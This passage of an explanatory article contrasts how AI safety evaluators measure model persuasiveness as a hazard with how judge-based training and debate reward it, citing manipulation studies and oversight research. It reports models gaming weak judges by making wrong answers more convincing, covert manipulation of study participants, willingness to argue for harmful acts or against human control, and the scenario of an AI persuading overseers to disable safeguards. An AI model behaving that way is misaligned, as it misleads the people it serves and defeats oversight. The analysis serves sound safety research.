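# Persuasiveness in AI: measured as a danger, rewarded in training

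## Persuasion scores and training rewards: what each measures

In AI research, persuasiveness is how much an AI system's output changes what a person or another AI model believes or does. This includes any influence through communication, whether or not the new belief is true. Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, and it treats their persuasiveness in two opposite ways. Safety evaluators measure it as a danger, because a model that can change minds could use that ability to do harm. Developers also train models on the verdicts of judges, and a model gets a higher reward when its answers convince the judge. A judge is the person or model whose verdict on an output researchers record as a measurement or use as a reward.

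Google DeepMind treats changing people's minds as a risk in its safety framework and has rewarded it in a training experiment. The company reports (Google DeepMind, 2026) that it has added a capability level for harmful manipulation to the framework, to track models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes training a model on mathematics problems with a reward for each vote it won from a judge. This tension dates back to at least 2018, when *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, an early research agenda, listed as an open question whether people could accurately judge a debate between AI systems that were better than people at persuasion and deception.

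### How a persuasion test works

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged text messages with a randomly assigned AI system or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the same stance again. Because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the argument, a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The persuasion score is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. Ordinary online workers acting as persuaders scored 4.7.

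In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a variant with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants in one group chatted for at least five exchanges with a model instructed to favour one side, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers then compared the two groups' odds of a belief strengthening or flipping, and offered participants a chance to act on the belief, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

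They call the result persuasive efficacy. The name is deliberately neutral, since a belief can shift through rational persuasion (relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine) or through manipulation, which bypasses or impairs the listener's reasoning. They had to count manipulative cues in the transcripts separately to find out how often the model used manipulative tactics. The score also doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so a 10-point shift towards a falsehood counts as much as a 10-point shift towards a fact.

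### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. Finally, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use a reward model because the last step needs a great many ratings, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect.

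A widely used algorithm for that last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse in detail in *Rate or Fate?*. The model answers the same question several times. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Answers that score above average become more probable, whatever the reason for their score, and the rest become less probable. An answer's truth affects this update only through the reward.

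In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as the judge. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a weaker model read each problem and its proposed solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so a solution with six earned 0.75. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no judge to convince because it uses an automatic check, such as a comparison with a reference answer or a set of software tests. The check can still be wrong. As Rad and colleagues point out, software tests cover only some cases, so a faulty program can pass them.

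In debate, a model argues against an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In debate training, that verdict is the reward, and one model's win is the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues used a version in which one model writes a solution and a critic argues against it, so that if the solver earns r, the critic earns 1 − r. In consultancy, the comparison case without an opponent, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

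### Assigned claims and chosen answers

On paper the persuasion score and the training reward look much alike. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, define persuasive effectiveness as

score = μ_T − μ_0,

where μ_0 is the listener's initial belief in the claim that the speaker wants accepted, and μ_T is the belief after the last round. They then paid exactly this number as a reward (with a small bonus for correct formatting). Their model played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and a second model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three rounds.

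Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did something similar with human listeners. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This is a form of best-of-N, in which a scorer keeps the best of N samples as a stand-in for training that takes less compute. They then measured belief change with a before-and-after test, so they reported the same quantity they had optimized.

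An approval reward differs from a persuasion score in two ways. It measures the judge's final belief (μ_T) without subtracting the initial belief (μ_0), and it measures belief in whatever answer the model chose to give. The first difference hardly matters because, for a given listener and claim, μ_0 doesn't depend on the model's reply, so the reply that maximizes μ_T also maximizes μ_T − μ_0.

It matters a great deal whether a model chooses the claim it argues for. A model that is assigned a claim, like a prosecutor who must argue for guilt, can raise its score only by being more persuasive. A model that picks its own answer can also pick a better one. If the judge is any good, correct answers are easier to get accepted, so approval rewards being right, whereas a score on assigned claims rewards only persuasion.

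*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of consultancy. In the assigned version, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, which was correct half the time. In the open version, the consultant chose which answer to defend. Ordinary approval training resembles the open version, because nobody tells a model in RLHF or RLAIF what to conclude.

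### Where the reward comes from

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each answer, and an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer 0. Three numbers fix the expected reward:

- a, the model's accuracy: the share of its answers that are correct
- t, the correct acceptance rate: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts
- f, the false acceptance rate: the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts

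Correct answers that the judge accepts make up a share a·t of all answers. Wrong answers that the judge accepts make up (1 − a)·f. Nothing else earns anything, so

expected reward = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same decomposition for AI judges that have no reference answer. The decomposition also holds for graded rewards, such as a share of votes, if t and f are the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. The formula for the judge's own accuracy is similar, but it uses 1 − f in place of f because the judge is right when it rejects a wrong answer: a·t + (1 − a)·(1 − f).

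Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, to a judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3. The judge accepts 48 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.60, and it judges 76 of the 100 correctly. Training then raises the reward to 0.65, which could happen in any of the following ways.

| | a | t | f | Reward | Judge's accuracy | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
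| Before training | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| More correct answers | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers better explained | 0.60 | 0.883 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.583 |
| Wrong answers made more convincing | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.375 |

The reward is identical in the last three rows. If the model solves more problems, the judge is about as reliable as before. If it explains its correct answers better, the judge makes fewer mistakes. If it makes its wrong answers more convincing, the judge accepts 17 of the 40 instead of 12, and would have done better without listening to the model. A training algorithm that receives only the reward cannot tell these outcomes apart, and neither can a researcher who looks only at the reward curve, so neither can tell whether the model has learned to inform its judge or only to persuade it.

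The last row describes a problem researchers call reward hacking, which means gaining reward through errors in the reward signal instead of doing the intended task. When those errors are a judge's systematic mistakes, it is called judge hacking.

How strongly training rewards convincing wrong answers depends on the model's accuracy, a. A small rise in t, the judge's approval rate for correct answers, adds a times that rise to the reward, while a small rise in f, the approval rate for wrong answers, adds (1 − a) times that rise. At a = 0.6, better explanations of correct answers increase the reward somewhat more than equally large gains in the appeal of wrong ones. At a = 0.2, the gains from wrong answers add four times as much. Zhou uses the same arithmetic to show that the judge's approval can exceed the model's true accuracy by at most 1 − a. Convincing errors can therefore add little reward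 for a model that is nearly always right, but more for weak models and on hard tasks, where accuracy is lower.

Adding an opponent does not remove the ambiguity. A critic that earns 1 − r does better both when it exposes wrong answers, which lowers f, and when it talks the judge out of correct ones, which lowers t.

### Telling informing from persuading

The rows of the table differ in a, t and f, which anyone can measure with an answer key that the judge never sees. Zhou measured them using Qwen3-4B, a small language model that answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou held back the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Approval rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In the run for which Zhou gives the breakdown, f rose from 0.651 to 0.906 while t stayed at about 0.96, so nearly all of the extra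 approval went to wrong answers.

The difference t − f condenses the judge's discernment into one number, which statisticians call Youden's J or informedness. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to correctness, and negative for one that prefers errors. In Zhou's run it fell from 0.313 to 0.059. Rearranging the decomposition shows why it matters for training:

expected reward = f + a·(t − f).

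Greater accuracy changes the average reward in proportion to J, the rate at which the judge accepts right answers (t) minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (f). Rad and colleagues studied how this affects training in a simplified model of GRPO. If t and f stay constant, wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. A mediocre judge with a positive J therefore slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome.

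That result is reassuring, but it assumes that t and f stay fixed. Rad and colleagues note that they may drift during training, and a model changes them when it learns to produce wrong answers that its judge accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, recorded this drift under GRPO. One judge, a version of the open model OLMo with about a billion parameters, accepted 43 per cent of a smaller model's wrong answers at the start of training and 99 per cent later. Since t cannot exceed 1, J was by then at most 0.01. The smaller model's accuracy on new problems fell from 0.33 to 0.02. When Wang replaced the judge with an answer key and changed nothing else, the same model finished at 0.32.

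Such a control run also helps to interpret a rise in f, which need not mean that a model has become more persuasive. If training removes the obvious errors, the wrong answers that remain may be subtle ones that any judge would find harder to catch. Zhou also trained a model on the answer key. Its accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed. Training on the judge's verdicts raised approval by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the gap to widen.

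No single summary number can replace all three rates. Approval minus accuracy, Zhou's main measure, is 0.05 in the table both when correct answers are better explained and when wrong ones are more convincing. J can improve even when the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers. For example, if t rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and f from 0.30 to 0.40, J rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The false acceptance rate should have its own column because a false acceptance rewards the model for an invalid answer, and such errors are common. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they made up at least 70 per cent of the judge's mistakes in 14 of 20 conditions.

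The judge's plain accuracy is flawed in a different way, because it changes with a even when the judge stays the same. Some researchers avoid this by testing the judge on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + J)/2. Kenton and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between being correct and being accepted. It equals J multiplied by √(a(1 − a) / (R(1 − R))), where R is the expected reward, so it also depends on the model's accuracy, though it always has the same sign as J.

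Averages also don't show where errors occur. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes RLVR with imperfect software tests. In one run, the overall figures stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance, yet nearly half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

All of these measurements need an answer key, and a developer who has one can train on it directly, without a judge. Kenton and colleagues make the same point, and they deliberately kept the correct answers out of debate training to imitate tasks that have no key, such as open-ended research or summaries of long documents. Most of the evidence on a, t and f therefore comes from mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which stand in for tasks where a developer has only a judge's approval to train on.

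## The case for treating persuasiveness as a hazard

Evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities to learn what harm it could do if nobody intervened, whether through misuse or by itself. Persuasion fits awkwardly among these capabilities because people routinely persuade one another without doing harm. The case for including it is that one system can reach many people, persuasion can serve many purposes, and listeners can easily miss it.

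### Reach, purpose and detection

A model can hold millions of conversations at once and adapt each to the listener at low cost, while a human canvasser or fraudster holds one at a time. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) points out that an argument that fails with one person may work on another, so even a low success rate could change many minds. If every copy of a model pushes in the same direction, their errors also won't cancel out the way those of many independent persuaders might.

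Persuasion can serve any aim. Terrorist recruiters, political campaigns and swindlers could all use it, and a model might also use it for ends of its own. Kowal and colleagues describe a commonly hypothesized way of losing control of AI, in which a system influences people to disable or bypass its safeguards. Persuasion is unusual among dangerous capabilities because it acts on the people whose judgement those safeguards depend on. A model wouldn't have to break into anything if it could convince its overseers that it was safe.

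Manipulation is also hard to police when its targets don't notice it. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes covertness part of its definition of manipulation. A study by Akbulut and colleagues gives this worry some support. In its public policy conversations, the model had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Participants nonetheless rated it 3.5 out of 5 on average for giving a "balanced and objective perspective" when those instructions included manipulative tactics, and 3.7 when they did not. Its average rating for helpfulness was above 4 in both cases. Participants therefore leaned, on average, towards rating a one-sided model as balanced, but the researchers give no ratings for an impartial model, so it is unclear how much of the bias participants detected.

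Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to people by trying to bypass their reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm is the damage done when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for them. Developers and regulators mostly classify persuasion by its outcomes.

### How developers and regulators classify persuasion

Tests for dangerous AI capabilities included persuasion early on. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, traces the field to Shevlane and colleagues, who proposed evaluating extreme risks, and Phuong and colleagues, who turned that proposal into working tests. Phuong's team at Google DeepMind published its evaluations in 2024. They covered persuasion and deception, along with hacking, self-proliferation and a model's ability to reason about itself.

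OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The company uses the framework to decide when a model's capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The threshold for the highest level, "Critical," was a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

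OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said the framework covers only risks of severe harm, and that persuasion does not meet its criteria. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

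Outside observers disagreed about the decision. One critic quoted in Fortune (2025) called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought it reasonable to leave malicious persuasion to the terms of service. The researcher argued that developers can hardly test for this risk before release, and that it is more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a model helping someone build a chemical weapon. Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

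By contrast, Google DeepMind introduced a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of its framework, in April 2026. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the level as enough manipulative ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, so that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. Before releasing a model that reaches this level, the company would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable, based on a safety case (a structured argument that its safeguards are sufficient).

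Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory. It recommends the same protection against theft as for models that reach its weapons or cyberattack levels, but argues against more burdensome measures because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. In version 3.1, the company also introduced lower warning levels for significant but less than severe harm. It set them for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

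The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control. By December 2025 its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework excludes persuasion, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four of the code's risks, including harmful manipulation.

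As Akbulut and colleagues note, the code and the AI Act both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The researchers consider that too narrow for testing before release, when evaluators can reliably observe only how the model behaves and can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants to measure it.

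Developers differ as much in how they test persuasion as in how they classify it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a risk that could lead to mass disinformation campaigns, but xAI tests for it with MakeMeSay, a word game devised by OpenAI. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword without using the word itself, and loses if the other guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of games against a small model, compared with 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that its model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, on the grounds that it did badly even on a particularly simple test. The inference is weak, because a model could be poor at steering a chatbot towards a codeword and still be good at changing a person's mind about a tax or an investment.

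### What Akbulut and colleagues found

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on people instead. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in total, one study for each combination of the three subjects and three countries. About a third of the participants read the one-sided information cards, and the rest chatted with the model, which had a covert goal and one of two sets of instructions. With explicit steering, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. With non-explicit steering, they instead told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

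The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a participant who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80 out of 100. They counted a belief as flipped if a participant who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. The money outcomes were a donation to a campaign group, a bonus of about a pound or a dollar staked on the participant's final portfolio, and a bonus given up for a supplement trial. The organizations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

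| Share of participants | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investments: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investments: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investments: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
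| Supplements: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Supplements: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects on investments. Compared with the cards, explicit steering multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by 4.76, the odds of a flip by 3.44 and the odds of staking the bonus by 1.52. On public policy, it multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by 1.46 and of a flip by 2.10. It raised the share of participants willing to sign a petition from 34 to 40 per cent, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. On supplements, explicit steering produced more flips than the cards, while non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Neither kind of steering had a detectable effect on paying for a trial.

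Because the cards were one-sided too, the study measures how much a conversation adds to biased reading, not how much it changes minds compared with no persuasion at all. The cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17 per cent of participants in the investment studies, against 58 per cent in the supplement studies, where they were reviews from a focus group. The high ratio for investments therefore partly reflects weak cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two other explanations: conversation may help people with technical material, and safety training on health topics may have made the model less engaging about supplements.

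Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a finding from one country may not hold in another. On policy and supplements, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on offer even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs, so belief change is a poor guide to behaviour.

### How often a model tries, and how often it succeeds

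Evaluators distinguish a model's efficacy from its propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics. To check whether the two rise together, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (casting some group as the enemy). At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent with non-explicit steering.

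Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as non-explicit steering, but on public policy the two didn't differ significantly in strengthened beliefs, flipped beliefs, petitions or donations. On investments, explicit steering did strengthen more beliefs, and on supplements it did better on both belief measures, although the researchers did not count cues in those conversations. They conclude that how often a model manipulates does not *consistently* predict whether it succeeds, which is a weaker claim than that manipulation never helps.

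Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side, while othering and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more belief change. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. A model might also appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective. The automatic count of these cues matched expert labels on 95 per cent of clear examples, but matched human raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones.

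Results differ when the listener is simulated. Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 1,000 scenarios with each of 13 models, then scored the conversations for 15 manipulation strategies. The more manipulative a model was, the less the simulated user kept to its own judgement, with a correlation of −0.89. That correlation is between averages, and such correlations are usually stronger than those between individual conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also found more manipulation when a model played the participant. The share of replies with manipulative cues rose to 64.5 per cent with explicit steering and 22.3 per cent with non-explicit steering. Simulations are useful for finding out what a model will try, but because the listener is also a language model, they are a doubtful guide to what works on people.

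Yue and colleagues also found that four of the five most capable models they ranked had the highest manipulation scores. The exception was GPT-5.4, so developers may be able to make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

The distinction has already affected a release decision. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports more manipulative cues in the new model's replies than in those of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not testers asked for persuasion. A study with 610 participants found no statistically significant difference in efficacy between the two models. Google DeepMind bases its decision mainly on efficacy, and judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the harmful manipulation level.

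Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, dispute that reading. They note that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled from the old model to the new one, but that the error bars were too wide for even a doubling to be significant. They think Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more persuasive as well as more willing to persuade. That may be too confident, since error bars that wide are also consistent with no change in persuasiveness. But they are right that a study too small to detect a doubling offers little reassurance.

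### Will a model argue for something harmful?

Researchers can't ethically test how often a model talks people into terrorism, so Kowal and colleagues measure only whether it tries. An attempt is any content that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, one model is told to argue for a statement, a second plays a sceptical user, and a third judges whether the latest message tries to persuade. The 600 statements fall into six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and uncontroversially harmful acts such as violent crime.

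Kowal and colleagues published the first results in August 2025. Models that refused direct requests for help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash argued for controversial claims and conspiracy theories almost every time. They tried to persuade less often on the harmful topics, but even the one that tried least did so in about a quarter of cases.

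In the February 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues found that different developers' models had diverged. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for harmful acts. They also refused 15 to 20 per cent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control, which earlier models had hardly ever refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request on the harmful topics, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, and compliance rates for the year's Gemini Pro releases rose and fell without a trend.

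These results suggest that a model's willingness depends heavily on how its developer trains it and whether the developer checks for this behaviour before release. They cover only persuasion on request, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that quietly builds a user's trust to pursue its own goal would be a different case. A refusal also does not show how persuasive the model would have been. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google's human studies, by contrast, measured general ability and did not test safeguards on topics such as terrorism, which the company covers in other work.

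### Objections and replies

King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour in the real world. Participants chose between invented funds with a pound or a dollar at stake, and people may change their minds more readily when little depends on it. Akbulut and colleagues reply that they could not ethically cause real harm, and that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. Their experiments left out conditions that might make a model more persuasive, such as voice and video, detailed personal profiles, and companionship or romance. The real effects could therefore be larger or smaller than the estimates.

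Another objection is that the effects are small. The model added two or three percentage points to donations, which might be due to chance, and on supplements it did little better than a set of cards. The usual reply is that small effects add up across many users. Non-explicit steering raised petition signing by about five points. If that effect held outside the study, it would mean some 50,000 extra signatures among a million people, but only if everyone were pushed the same way. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive models, much of their influence could cancel out. The argument from scale is therefore strongest where one actor controls a widely used system, or where no organized group is pushing the target the other way, as in fraud.

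The effects may also fade. Akbulut and colleagues recorded beliefs and choices straight after the conversation, so their study can't show how long the changes lasted. Duration matters a great deal for political attitudes but less for a payment or a signature, because the new belief has to last only until the person pays or signs.

A more serious objection is that persuasive models can also do good. Kowal and colleagues list uses such as helping people quit smoking, talking them out of conspiracy theories and encouraging vaccination. A developer that simply made its models less persuasive would lose these benefits too. Evaluators answer that they are targeting harmful manipulation, not persuasion as such. King contrasts a model that provides facts for a sound medical decision with one that uses fear to push someone into a bad one. Google DeepMind's capability level requires severe harm, not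 just changed minds.

That answer works better as a definition than as a measurement. An efficacy score doesn't distinguish between the two models in King's example. On public policy, a model told not to deceive changed about as many minds as one told to manipulate. Both models had a hidden goal and argued for only one side. Even if they persuaded people mainly with facts and reasons, which could be seen as good news, they could have misled people by choosing which true facts to mention. None of the eight cues covers that tactic.

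## The case for rewarding what convinces a judge

Developers train on a judge's verdict mostly because much professional work has no answer key or tests to score it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The task leaves many choices open and has unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Only human judgement can assess the result, and even an expert would find that hard.

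A fallible judge still rewards accuracy as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Trainers argue that it usually will, because the facts support a correct answer, while an advocate for a wrong one has to hide some of them or explain them away. Correct answers can lose this advantage when a task is too hard for the judge. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), expect that where nobody knows the true answer, almost any incentive scheme will favour the answer that sounds plausible to supervisors over the model's best guess. Debate is meant to restore the advantage by rewarding a second model for finding flaws in the first one's answer.

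### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two models debate and a human judge follows an instruction such as to choose the model that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), though the two models may give the same answer. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds, both models will be honest at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. They present the claim as an empirical one that may be true in some settings and false in others.

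*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how such a game could help a judge who can't assess the whole answer. One model writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the coder assumes. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

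The judge in this example hears one line of argument of the many the models could have pursued. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a game of Go. An amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two professionals can still watch them play one game, count the score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player. One game is good evidence only if both sides play well, and the same is true of a debate.

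### How a weak judge can check a strong debater

Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The problems the judge can then decide depend on how many statements it receives about a question q.

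| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, x | some x makes H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two, x and a reply y | some x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number | the same pattern continues, with the two sides alternating | PSPACE |

P contains the problems the judge can solve alone, and NP contains those for which it can check a proof supplied by someone else. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

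Approval training with a single model corresponds to NP, since the model offers an answer with an explanation and the judge checks it. If the model recommends Alaska for a holiday, the judge can check its claims about Alaska, but no short explanation can prove that nowhere else is better. An opposing model can suggest Bali, and it wins if Bali is better. The first model might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the opponent might answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If a perfect opponent can't find a better destination, the judge has good reason to accept Alaska.

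Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a debate can shrink a huge calculation. In a small version, a model claims there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. Required to give a count for each half of the range, it says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so the opponent disputes the second. The model keeps halving the disputed range, and the opponent keeps picking the half that contains the error. After six splits they reach 91, which the model has counted as prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules against the model.

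The judge has checked six additions and one number instead of a hundred numbers. Each split halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would need only about 30 splits. A model that gave the right count at the start could defend it, because it could also give the right count for every half its opponent disputed.

Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy and that they don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it to show that, in principle, the models' abilities, rather than the judge's, could limit what debate can teach.

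They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images, where winning meant defeating all nine possible wrong digits. In that version, the liar had to name its digit at the start. When the liar could adapt its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

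### Why the debaters should be persuasive

A safety evaluator would see a model trained to win arguments as a hazard. Irving and colleagues anticipated this worry about debate, listing it under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They reply that each debater chooses what to argue for, so it can always choose the truth, and they hope the most convincing strategy will be to reveal subtle arguments rather than mislead.

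An honest debater also needs persuasive skill, because if it finds a flaw but can't explain it to the judge, it will lose to a fluent liar. Debate's proponents therefore want both sides to be as convincing as possible, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports supporting evidence from models that had no debate training.

Irving and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding both models when both seem honest, because the judge has no independent definition of honesty and the models could collude on a consistent set of lies. In a zero-sum game, each model gains by exposing the other's lies.

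A single model trained on approval also learns to convince, but no opponent is rewarded for pointing out what it omits. A judge who hears no contrary evidence can't tell whether there is none or the advocate is hiding it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), when judges questioned a single advocate, 52 per cent of their mistakes involved failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest one. An opponent could supply that evidence.

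If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, adding an opponent should reduce how often the judge accepts false claims by more than it reduces how often the judge accepts true ones. This depends on how well the debaters argue, whether they can break their dispute into simpler ones, and how the judge decides the final question.

### When neither side can find the flaw

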